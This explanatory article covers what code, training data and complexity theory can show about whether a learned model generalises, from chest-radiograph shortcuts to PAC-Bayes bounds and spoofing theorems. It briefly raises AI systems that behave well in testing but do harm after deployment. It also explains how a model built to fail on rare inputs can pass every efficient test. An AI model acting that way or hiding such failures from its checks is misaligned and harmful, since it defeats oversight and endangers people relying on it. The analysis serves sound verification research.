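# Verifying that a learned model generalises: what its code and training data can show, and what computational complexity rules out

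## What it would mean to verify that a model generalises

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct outputs on inputs outside its training data. A training program adjusts a model until it fits a collection of examples, but a model that fits those examples well can behave very differently on other inputs. Verifying that a model generalises means establishing how often it will err on new inputs, with evidence that another party, the verifier, can check. The verifier might be a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, or a regulator, and its computing time is limited. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of its input.

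AI safety researchers ask the same question about much more general systems. The basic reason, according to *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is that training data fix behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and infinitely many functions match the data there but differ elsewhere. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that current methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, work by shaping the training distribution. These methods therefore have the same problem. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson treats alignment itself as a problem of generalising to unfamiliar inputs. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing, so the important question is whether it will continue to do so after deployment. AISI's *Computational Complexity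 Theory* describes the case that worries researchers most, a system that behaves as desired throughout training and evaluation but does harm under conditions that arise only later.

### A classifier that changes hospitals

Chest radiography is an easier case. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two neural networks on scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then ran both on held-out NIH scans and on scans from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

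The training data here are NIH scans, each with labels for findings such as edema (fluid in the lungs). The function that a trained network computes, from scan to labels, is its hypothesis. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the standard definition of error. Inputs x come from a distribution D, a target function f assigns the correct label, and the error of a hypothesis h is

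error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

For the same weights, this quantity is the population error if D is the distribution that produced the training data, and the out-of-distribution error if D is some other distribution, such as that of Stanford's patients and scanners.

The two can differ a great deal. One of the networks detected 42.4% of edema cases at NIH but, with the same decision threshold, 0.8% at Stanford (one case out of 121). It still tended to give higher scores to scans with edema than to scans without. By contrast, the second network's detection rate for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 49.5% at NIH to 70.0% at Stanford.

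Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, identified one way such failures arise. They found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system a scan came from (99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, so recognising the hospital was a useful shortcut for predicting pneumonia. A network trained on scans from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two places and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. (AUC is the probability that a random positive case receives a higher score than a random negative one.) Ranking scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. When Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally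 common at both sites, the drop at Indiana disappeared.

### Model code and training code

"Code" can refer to two programs. The model code, which consists of the architecture and weights, computes the model's outputs. The training code produced the model from the training data, and it includes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A verifier with the model code can run the classifier on any scan and examine its internals. If it also has the training code and data, it can repeat the training and confirm where the weights came from.

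Neither the model code nor the training code contains the correct diagnosis for a new scan. Suppose that two target functions agree on every training scan and disagree on every other possible scan. Both programs and the training data would be the same whichever target is correct, but a yes-or-no classifier that errs on 1% of new scans under the first target errs on 99% under the second. Any conclusion about the model's error on new scans therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that the training scans were drawn at random from D and that the model comes from a limited set of functions.

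The training record also doesn't help define the model, since the weights already determine every output. But it may make some facts about the model easier to compute. Aaronson relays an open question from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. If a property depends only on the trained model, but can be computed efficiently only with the training data and the random choices made in training, could a short digest of the training process serve as well?

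### When fresh labelled samples are available

A fresh sample is an example from the relevant distribution that played no part in training. Suppose a verifier has n of them, drawn independently and correctly labelled, and counts the model's mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed error rate is off by ε or more:

Pr[|observed error − true error| ≥ ε] ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a 5% chance of being wrong (δ = 0.05), that is 18,445 samples. The formula does not depend on the number of weights or on how training went. The verifier does not need to see the code or trust whoever supplied it. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) makes this point about a user who can only submit inputs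 to an untrusted provider's model. The user needs one query per labelled example to check whether the model's answer is correct, but may need many more to check that no small change to the input would change the answer.

A certificate is evidence that a verifier can check and that guarantees a stated bound, except with a stated probability of error. The tested sample is the simplest example.

The independence of test examples matters more than their number. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for distribution shift, includes a task in which a model trained on tissue images from some hospitals must find tumours in images from another. In the version that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes, the test set from the new hospital has 85,054 image patches, far more than 18,445, but they all come from ten slides. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so the set carries much less information than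 85,054 independent patches would.

The model must also be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. If a developer tests k models on the sample and picks the best, the 2/δ in the formula becomes 2k/δ, and a thousand candidates raise the requirement to about 53,000. Low error on the training data therefore proves little by itself, because training has already used those examples to select one model from an enormous set. Learning theory calls this set a hypothesis class and measures its richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive above a threshold" on a line have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. Servedio explains that the VC dimension determines, up to constant factors, how many examples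 are necessary and sufficient for learning from the class.

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n reaches roughly 3/p. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, a verifier needs about three million samples with no failures. Hoeffding's inequality with ε set to one in a million would require 1.8 trillion, because it doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. A perfect score on 3,000 scans, the size of the Hanoi test set, would show only that the error rate is below about 0.1%, at the same confidence level.

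### What a verifier may lack

Verification becomes hard when the verifier lacks fresh inputs, correct labels, enough samples to see rare failures, or access to the distribution the model will run on.

Fresh inputs can be expensive or impossible to obtain. In *Spoofing Generalization*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) imagine a drug company that publishes a treatment model and its trial data. Checking the model independently would require a second trial. They formalise this difficulty with a distribution whose valid inputs are easy to recognise but hard to generate. There, under cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can build a model that fits its training data but does not generalise, and no efficient test can distinguish it from one that does.

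Correct labels are scarce even where scans are plentiful. The labels in the large public radiography collections come mostly from software that processes radiologists' reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) give an example of a report that the software labelled as pneumonia although the radiologist had found nothing to suggest it. Two board-certified radiologists who reviewed a subset of the labels disagreed with many of them. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the measured error can differ from the true error by up to η in either direction, and collecting more scans does not shrink that margin. Label quality can also make a model appear more accurate at a new site. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks, and both ranked scans more accurately in Hanoi than at NIH. The researchers consider this consistent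 with the cleaner labels in Hanoi, which were set by a consensus of five radiologists.

The four public collections that Rafferty and Rajan study hold 874,414 images in total, less than a third of the three million needed to support a claim that a model's failure rate is below one in a million. AISI lists estimating the probability of rare failures, with or without sampling, as an open problem.

Developers often lack access to the deployment distribution because they do not know where the model will be used. Even with test scans from the new hospital, the results can be hard to interpret. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compares the usual test on a new hospital's patients with a test on only those who resemble the development population. A performance gap that looks like a defect of the model can partly reflect a different mix of patients, although at one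 hospital in the study the gap stayed pronounced after matching. For some simple hypothesis classes, TDS learning (testable learning with distribution shift) is a partial remedy. The learner either outputs a classifier with a certified error on the new distribution or outputs none.

### Using a trusted model in place of labels

A verifier with only unlabelled inputs can still bound a model's error if it has a second model that it trusts. Suppose this reference model has error at most 2% and disagrees with the model under test on 5% of inputs. Wherever the tested model is wrong, either the two disagree or the reference is also wrong, so the tested model's error is at most 5% + 2% = 7%. Wherever the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the tested model's error is at least 5% − 2% = 3%. If the 5% is an estimate from 18,445 unlabelled inputs, the range widens to between 2% and 8%.

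It follows that anyone who can learn the target function can also verify a model of it. A learning algorithm in Servedio's sense takes labelled examples of any target function in a given class and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε. A verifier can run such an algorithm on data it trusts, use the output as a reference model, and count how often the model being verified disagrees with it. Verification in this sense never takes much more work than learning from scratch.

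The argument has limited practical use. The comparison cannot show that a model's error is lower than the reference's own, and buyers of a state-of-the-art classifier seldom have a better one to compare it with. The 2% must also hold on the distribution used for the comparison. Two networks trained on the same NIH scans may have learned the same shortcut, in which case they will agree on wrong answers at Stanford.

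### Terms from complexity theory

Some limits on verification concern computing time and would remain however much a verifier knew about statistics. They rely on a few standard terms.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One of them is deciding whether a given network flags edema on a given scan, which only requires running the network.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short witness that an efficient algorithm can check. Deciding whether any input makes a given network output 1 is in NP, because an input that does so is the witness. Aaronson notes that this problem is also NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

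The class co-NP is defined like NP, but with short witnesses for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. One example is the question "Does this network output 0 on every input?" A single input with a nonzero output shows that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no such input exists.

#P is the class of counting problems, such as the exact number of inputs on which a network outputs 1. Its hardest members, the #P-complete problems, are at least as hard as anything in NP. One of them is the permanent of a matrix (the formula for the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus), which Moitra and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Random sampling estimates the corresponding fraction easily to within a fixed margin, so the difficulty lies in exact counts and very small fractions.

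Worst-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of a problem. Many instances may still be easy, possibly including the networks that ordinary training produces. Average-case hardness is stronger. It means that every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of instances drawn at random from a stated distribution.

A cryptographic assumption is an unproven but widely used claim that a particular problem is hard on random instances, such as factoring the product of two large random primes. Hardness theorems for learning need some assumption of this general kind, as Servedio explains, because nobody has proved even that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could learn any target function that a polynomial-size circuit computes. A verifier with trusted labelled examples and a supply of unlabelled inputs could then train its own reference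 model for any such target and easily check someone else's model against it.

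## What training data and training code can certify

A verifier who has the training examples but no fresh labelled ones can sometimes use the model's performance on them to bound its population error. Because training selected the model for that performance, any valid bound must account for the selection, usually by measuring the size of the set of models that training could have selected from.

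### Short descriptions

Fix a way of writing models as strings of bits, so that at most 2ᵇ models have descriptions of b bits. If one of them has a population error above ε, the chance that it correctly labels m independent training examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such bad model among the 2ᵇ does so is at most 2ᵇ·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the description-length bound, or Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every b-bit model that makes no training errors has

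population error ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

For a model of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (6,931 + 3)/1,000,000, or about 0.7%. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits, and the same formula gives about 11,000. Learning theorists call this bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. It would take about 11 billion examples to bring the bound below 1 and about 1.1 trillion to bring it to 1%.

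The bound covers all b-bit models at once, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the developer found this one. But the encoding must be fixed before the data is seen. Otherwise a developer could train a huge network and then encode it as the single bit "0".

If the model makes some training errors, Hoeffding's inequality replaces the first step, and the population error exceeds the training error by at most √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)). For the 10,000-bit model, the bound is 5.9 percentage points.

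Some models used in practice have short descriptions. A developer who adapts a fixed language model by searching for a good prompt has learned only the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), a 20-token prompt takes 312 bits, and 1,000 labelled examples give a margin of 33 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes such loose bounds to encodings that treat all prompts alike, and proposes more informative encodings. If an encoding favoured natural sentences and needed only 60 bits for the same prompt, the margin would fall to 15 points. These margins hold only if the language model was not trained on the 1,000 examples, since the encoding would otherwise depend on the data.

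### Uniform convergence and the size of the weights

Bit counts treat a network's weights as arbitrary strings. A more general approach, uniform convergence, looks for a margin that holds for every hypothesis in a class H at once:

Pr[ for all h in H, |population error(h) − training error(h)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The VC dimension of H gives such a margin. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) puts it at order dh/√m for networks with d layers of h units each, trained on m examples. Ignoring constants, the margin is about 21 for five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 training examples. Better analysis of the same class would not make the bound useful, because large networks can fit even randomly labelled data perfectly. The class therefore contains networks that are right on the training set and wrong almost everywhere else.

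Norm-based bounds depend on the size of a network's weights rather than their number. The bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter tested grow with how much each layer can stretch its input and how far training moved the weights from their starting values. They shrink as the correct class outscores the others by a wider margin. Researchers hoped that ordinary training would find networks with small norms, even though the set of possible networks also includes ones with large norms.

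To check this, Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on different numbers of examples, m, from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights after each small batch of examples, with one example per batch. Test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data would divide the test error by 2.7 and multiply the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds scaled better with m when the batches were larger, so the result partly reflects the training settings.

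### PAC-Bayes bounds and language models

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over models instead of a single one. The developer fixes a distribution P before seeing the data (the prior) and reports another, Q, after training (the posterior). In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)).

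KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. If Q consists of one model to which P gave probability 2⁻ᵇ, the divergence is b ln 2, as in the Occam bound. The advantage over the Occam bound comes when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. If P and Q are Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σ in each weight, centred on the initial weights w₀ and the trained weights w respectively, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). A network that still works well with a larger σ therefore gets a smaller bound.

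The bound then applies to the noisy network. Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to get a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network on MNIST. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) point out a similar restriction in work on large language models. Lotfi and colleagues' 2024 bound is non-vacuous for versions of Meta's Llama 2 compressed to 2 bits per weight, but it may not hold for the original. Compression helps because the Occam formula gives a lower bound when each weight takes fewer bits. For a billion weights, going from 16 bits to 2 reduces the number of examples needed to bring the bound below 1 from 11 billion to 1.4 billion. Than and Phan offer bounds for networks as trained.

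Another way to bound the original model's error is to count how often it disagrees with the compressed model, whose error is certified. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) develops bounds using certifiable surrogates such as the compressed model.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports figures for two small language models. Its complexity measure uses the number of features in a learned dictionary that are active on a calibration sample, instead of the number of weights. It measures loss in bits per predicted token, and a bound is vacuous if it exceeds the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

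| Model | Calibration sample | Measured loss | Bound | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

A loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to guessing among 165 equally likely tokens, and the best bound for GPT-2 Small, 14.84 bits, is equivalent to guessing among 29,000. The bound is non-vacuous, but it would not help anyone decide whether to use the model. By comparison, 200,000 independent fresh predictions, with the loss on each capped at 15.62 bits, would determine the average capped loss to within about 0.05 bits. These figures are also for next-token prediction, where a low average loss doesn't establish that a model's answers are correct. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable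 Rewards* (2026) studies a setting closer to correctness, in which a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards the right ones.

### Where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that for some models no refinement of uniform convergence can succeed. They shrank the class H as far as possible, to only the classifiers that training produces and whose test error is at most ε. The smallest margin uniform convergence could give was still at least 1 − ε.

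The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part that reveals the label and a noise part with far more dimensions than there are training examples. Training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so the weights contain the signal plus a copy of every training example's noise. The noise in a new input is nearly perpendicular to these copies, so the signal determines the output and the classifier labels the input correctly.

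Suppose we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label. Each example's noise is now the opposite of the copy stored in the classifier. If the noise is large enough, this mismatch outweighs the signal, and the classifier gets every altered example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the altered set was as likely to be drawn as the original. A margin that holds for nearly all training sets and all classifiers in H must therefore be large enough to cover a classifier with almost no population error and 100% error on the sample.

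Nagarajan and Kolter argue that this gap matters even though the classifier does better on the population than on the sample. Nearly all existing techniques bound the gap in both directions, and PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually cover only the harmful direction, are also nearly vacuous in the paper's examples. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

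### Why no measure is tight for every model

A vacuous bound might still rank models correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and found some promising measures and some surprising failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 measures setting by setting instead of on average. Each measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. A more recent position paper, *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), is also critical of these measures.

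Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved a limit on any estimator that uses the training set and the trained model to estimate the population error. If the hypothesis class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such estimator can come closer than about 1/8 to the population error for all learning algorithms and all distributions.

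Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely images and a model class that can label them in every possible way. A model from this class perfectly fits a training set of 500 of the images. If the learning algorithm happened to favour the correct labelling, the model's error is 0. If the algorithm chose at random among the labellings that fit, the model is wrong on about half of the unseen images, an error of 25%. The estimator receives the same model and training set in both cases, so its estimate is off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

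More computing time would help with the computational hardness of telling whether a model generalises, but not with this theorem. A valid bound of 3% is still a certificate, but the theorem limits how often such certificates are available, because a bound that is valid when the model happens to generalise badly has to be loose when it happens to generalise well. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorem covers and whether tightness in every case is worth asking for. They recommend that authors state the distributions or algorithms for which a bound is meant to be tight.

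A verifier who also knows the learning algorithm can do better in the example above, but Gastpar and colleagues show that another difficulty remains. They use functions that multiply each input number by a fixed coefficient, add the results and take the remainder after dividing by 11. Any two different functions of this kind agree on exactly 1/11 of inputs, so a learned function is either perfect or wrong on about 91% of inputs.

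Suppose the algorithm prefers a family of these functions with n free coefficients, and receives n examples. The examples give n equations in n unknowns, which have exactly one solution about 90% of the time, whatever the labels. The algorithm therefore usually finds a preferred function that fits the examples perfectly, even if the target lies outside the family. Gastpar and colleagues prove that no estimator, even one that knows the algorithm completely, gets within 45 percentage points of the true error more than 60% of the time. Guessing 0% or 91% at random would be right half the time. The example is artificial, but neural networks can represent the version that uses remainders on division by 2, and SGD can learn some of these functions with specific architectures.

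*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), by the same four researchers, relates the existence of a tight bound to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. Different distributions could have produced the same training set, so the population error can still vary once the training set is known. No estimate of that error can have a mean squared error below the remaining variance. In the example with 1,000 images, if errors of 0% and 25% are equally likely, the standard deviation is 12.5 percentage points. The researchers also show that a tight bound exists if removing several training examples barely changes the algorithm's loss. Whether any single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound is listed as an open question in their slides.

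### Stability of the training program

A training program is stable if small changes to its data have little effect on the model it produces. Uniform stability, the strongest version, requires that replacing one training example changes the loss on any input by at most γ, whatever the data. Stability limits overfitting because if the model would have done almost as well on a training example without having trained on it, its loss on that example is nearly as informative about its performance on new data as its loss on a fresh example.

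Better proofs have made the resulting bounds much tighter. The figures here assume losses between 0 and 1, a million training examples and γ = 0.001, and ignore constants and logarithms. The older bound allows a gap of about 1 between training loss and population loss, which is vacuous. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) improved this to 0.03. Later work reduced it to γ + 1/√m, or 0.002, and *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proved that no general bound can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

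Establishing stability for neural networks is harder. A program that fits random labels perfectly has a training error of 0 and, with two equally likely labels, a population error of 50%. This gap means the program cannot be uniformly stable with a small γ, since γ has to hold for every data set, including the randomly labelled one. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) makes a related criticism, that uniform stability cannot capture how much generalisation depends on the data. Researchers proved in 2016 that SGD is uniformly stable under certain conditions. But *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression* (2023) cites experiments from 2021 in which SGD on real networks was not very stable, even with regularisation.

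### Testing a training program by running it

Without a proof of stability, a verifier can retrain the model on slightly different data and see what changes. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, studied what such tests can establish. They call a training program (ε, δ)-stable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, removing one of its n training examples changes the trained model's prediction on a new input by at most ε. The tester can run the program on any data sets but cannot read its code. The probability that it certifies an unstable program must be at most α.

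If a program trains on n examples, and the tester has κn labelled examples and plenty of unlabelled ones, the tester certifies even a perfectly stable program with probability at most α/(1 − δ)^κ. With α = δ = 0.1 and only n labelled examples, this bound is 11%, barely better than certifying programs at random. For the same α and δ, the tester would need 22 times as many labelled examples as the program trains on before it could always certify a perfectly stable program.

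The proof takes a stable program and adds a hidden rule that, if the data include one particular rare scan, makes the predictions change drastically whenever an example is added or removed. If the scan appears in slightly more than a share δ of training sets, the modified program is unstable. But with probability about (1 − δ)^κ, none of the tester's data include the scan, and the two programs behave identically. A test that seldom certifies the modified program must therefore often reject the original.

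Kim and Barber's proof requires infinitely many possible inputs or labels, so that the tester cannot find the rare example by trying them all. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to finite data and adds a limit on computing. If the tester has only enough compute for κ full training runs, the same formula applies however much data it has. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the tester would need about 298 runs. For a large model, a single run may take so much compute that this is impractical.

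Anyone who read the code would notice a rule as crude as the one in the proof. Mathematicians can prove directly that simple methods, such as nearest-neighbour classification, are stable. Luo and Barber study black-box tests because modern training programs are often too complex for this kind of proof.

Similar limits apply to a regulator who wants to approve a training program that each hospital will run on its own scans. The regulator then needs to know the program's average error over random training sets, not the error of one trained model. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, show that black-box tests cannot reliably assess this average unless the available data are many times larger than one training set. Assuming the program is stable does not remove this limit, unless it is so stable that it produces essentially the same model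 from any training sample. Certifying one finished model is easier because a held-out sample is enough.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training is evidence that particular weights came from running a stated program on stated data. To provide this evidence, the developer can save the weights at regular intervals and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved copy, along with the data order and random choices. The verifier then reruns a random selection of the intervals and compares the results. If a developer faked 10% of the intervals, 29 random checks would catch at least one fake with 95% probability. Finding a single fake among 1,000 intervals with the same probability would take 950 checks. The verifier has to tolerate some mismatch because different computers produce slightly different numerical results. Cryptographic proofs can in principle replace the reruns, but they require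 considerable computation from the developer.

Such a proof can support the other certificates by helping to show that the developer fixed the prior before training, or that the test examples were not in the training set. It does not show how many other models the developer trained and discarded, and it gives no error rate by itself. The pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals could have a valid proof of training, since it learned that shortcut through honest training on real scans.

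Adding one of the bounds above would not show how the model will perform elsewhere either, because they all assume that the training examples and future inputs come from the same distribution. A bound computed from NIH scans would apply to new NIH scans, but it could be correct even for a network that detects only 0.8% of edema cases at Stanford.

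## Why no efficient test of generalisation works for every model

A verifier may have all the information that determines a model's error but not enough computing time to calculate it. Moitra and colleagues proved two theorems in which a developer releases a model that fits its training data and either generalises or does about as well as guessing, and no tester can tell which within a stated time limit. They call this spoofing, by analogy with an email that appears to come from a trusted sender. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car company publishes images and a classifier that labels all of them correctly. The company has designed the classifier to fail in rare lighting and weather, so that fatal accidents will damage trust in rivals who use it.

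### The game

An input is a string of n bits, and a target function gives each valid input a correct label, 0 or 1. The developer's training program takes a random sample of labelled inputs and produces a model that labels them all correctly. With probability 1/2 the model is right on every valid input; otherwise it is right on only half of them. The tester receives the sample and the model's code, and must determine which kind of model it is.

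A training program strongly spoofs the target if no polynomial-time tester is right more than 2/3 of the time, where guessing is right half the time. The proof would also work with 51% in place of 2/3. The tester can check whether any given string is a valid input. It may also have access to the training program's text, because the theorem covers every efficient tester, including one written for that program. But it must work without access to the program's random choices, and it has no efficient way to generate new valid inputs.

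Moitra and colleagues prove that strong spoofing is possible, with any polynomial number of training examples, if two cryptographic tools exist: indistinguishability obfuscation and unique signatures. In their proof, the correct label of every valid input is 1, so the tester can label any valid input correctly, but it still cannot find one that the model mislabels.

Weak spoofing needs no unproven assumption, but the developer must have more computing time than the tester. For any constants c and c′, there are targets and a training program for which no tester running in time of order n^c′, where n is the input length, can reliably tell the two kinds of model apart, given n^c training examples. This is guaranteed for infinitely many n, but not necessarily for all.

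| | Strong spoofing | Weak spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's time | any polynomial | a polynomial fixed in advance |
| Developer's time | polynomial | a larger polynomial than the tester's |
| Unproven assumptions | obfuscation and unique signatures | none |
| Generalising model | right on all inputs | right on nearly all inputs |
| Spoofed model | right on half | right on about half |
| What the tester lacks | new valid inputs | correct labels for new inputs |

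### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that people and algorithms cannot understand it, without changing its outputs. Ideally, the rewritten code would reveal only what one could learn by running it. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs, and proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same length and running time and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated copy came from. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1.

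For years, every proposed obfuscator of this kind relied on heuristics or newly conjectured assumptions. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) constructed one from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. Lin (2021) presented a version under the same title that needs three.

These results do not cover a tester with a quantum computer, so the strong theorem has good support against ordinary computers but remains open against quantum ones. Quantum attacks break one of its assumptions, and nobody has a quantum-resistant construction from well-founded assumptions (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, 2026). The main alternatives use lattices, mathematical structures that many quantum-resistant codes rely on. According to *Obfuscating Pseudorandom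 Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025), all current lattice-based candidates depend on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

This proof may not work under simpler assumptions. Barhoush and colleagues cite a result that, under standard complexity assumptions, rules out one broad way of building indistinguishability obfuscation from one-way functions, the most basic tool in cryptography. Proving a strong theorem from one-way functions alone would probably require a different argument.

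### Why a successful tester could forge signatures

In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The scheme is unique if each message has exactly one valid signature. It is secure if no efficient attacker can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures for other messages of its choice. In the strong theorem, every valid input contains several signatures. Anyone with the public key can check whether an input is valid, but generating a new valid input would normally require new signatures.

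Obfuscation alone does not hide whether a model generalises, because its guarantee covers only programs that agree on every input, and a generalising model and a spoofed one disagree on half of the valid inputs. Moitra and colleagues connect the two models through a chain of intermediate programs, each of which refuses to answer on inputs that contain certain signatures. Starting from the generalising model, each step adds one more signature to the refused set, until the program answers only on the training inputs. A chain that starts from the spoofed model ends with a program that computes the same function, so no efficient algorithm can distinguish obfuscated copies of the two final programs.

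Suppose some efficient tester is right 2/3 of the time. It labels generalising models good much more often than spoofed ones, but it labels the two final programs good at about the same rate. That rate must therefore change noticeably at some step along one of the chains. The programs before and after that step differ only on inputs that contain one particular signature, and no training input contains it.

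An attacker can use this change to discover the signature one bit at a time. To find the first bit, the attacker writes a third program that behaves like the program before the step if the bit is 0 and like the program after it if the bit is 1. The attacker doesn't need to know the signature to write this program, because the other two differ only on inputs that contain it, and the third program can read the bit from those inputs. The third program computes the same function as one of the other two, so the tester must treat obfuscated copies of those two programs in the same way. Running the tester many times shows which program the third one matches, and therefore what the bit is. Repeating this for every bit forges the signature, so no such tester can exist if the signature scheme is secure. Each message must have only one valid signature, because otherwise there would be no single first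 bit to find.

The chain must also be short enough for an efficient attacker to search. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and each input is built around a random string of 200 bits, which gives 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) valid inputs. Refusing the inputs one by one would take far too many steps. The signatures therefore cover short hashes of the string, which many inputs share. The proof uses 200 hash functions with 4,096 possible values each, so a chain has at most 200 × 4,096 = 819,200 steps. A new input escapes refusal only if all 200 of its hashes match hashes of training inputs. Each hash matches with probability at most 1/4, so a given input escapes with probability at most 4⁻²⁰⁰. The chance that any of the 2²⁰⁰ inputs escapes is therefore at most 2²⁰⁰ × 4⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰⁰.

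The same argument applies to any two efficient programs that agree on the training sample. The spoofed model could therefore fail on half of the inputs, on one input in a million, or on one group of patients.

### A toy version of the weak theorem

Suppose a table of one million bits contains all the correct labels, and each input points to one position in the table. A generator program produced the table from one of a billion possible keys. The training set covers 1,000 different positions. A generalising model contains the correct table. A spoofed model contains a table that is correct at the 1,000 training positions and random everywhere else, so it is right at about 50.05% of positions.

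The tester can read the model's whole table and choose any position, but it does not have the correct labels. If it had time to try all billion keys, as the developer does, it could find the one that fits the training examples and compare that key's table with the model's. A tester that can try only 1,000 keys has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one.

The tester might still detect a pattern without finding the key. To rule this out, assume that no algorithm as fast as the tester can distinguish the generator's output from random bits. Let a be the probability that the tester classifies a correct table as good, b the same probability for a spoofed table, and r the probability for a table of purely random bits whose training labels are taken from the table itself. The tester's accuracy is (1 + a − b)/2, so an accuracy above 2/3 requires a − b > 1/3. Then at least one of a − r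 and r − b exceeds 1/6.

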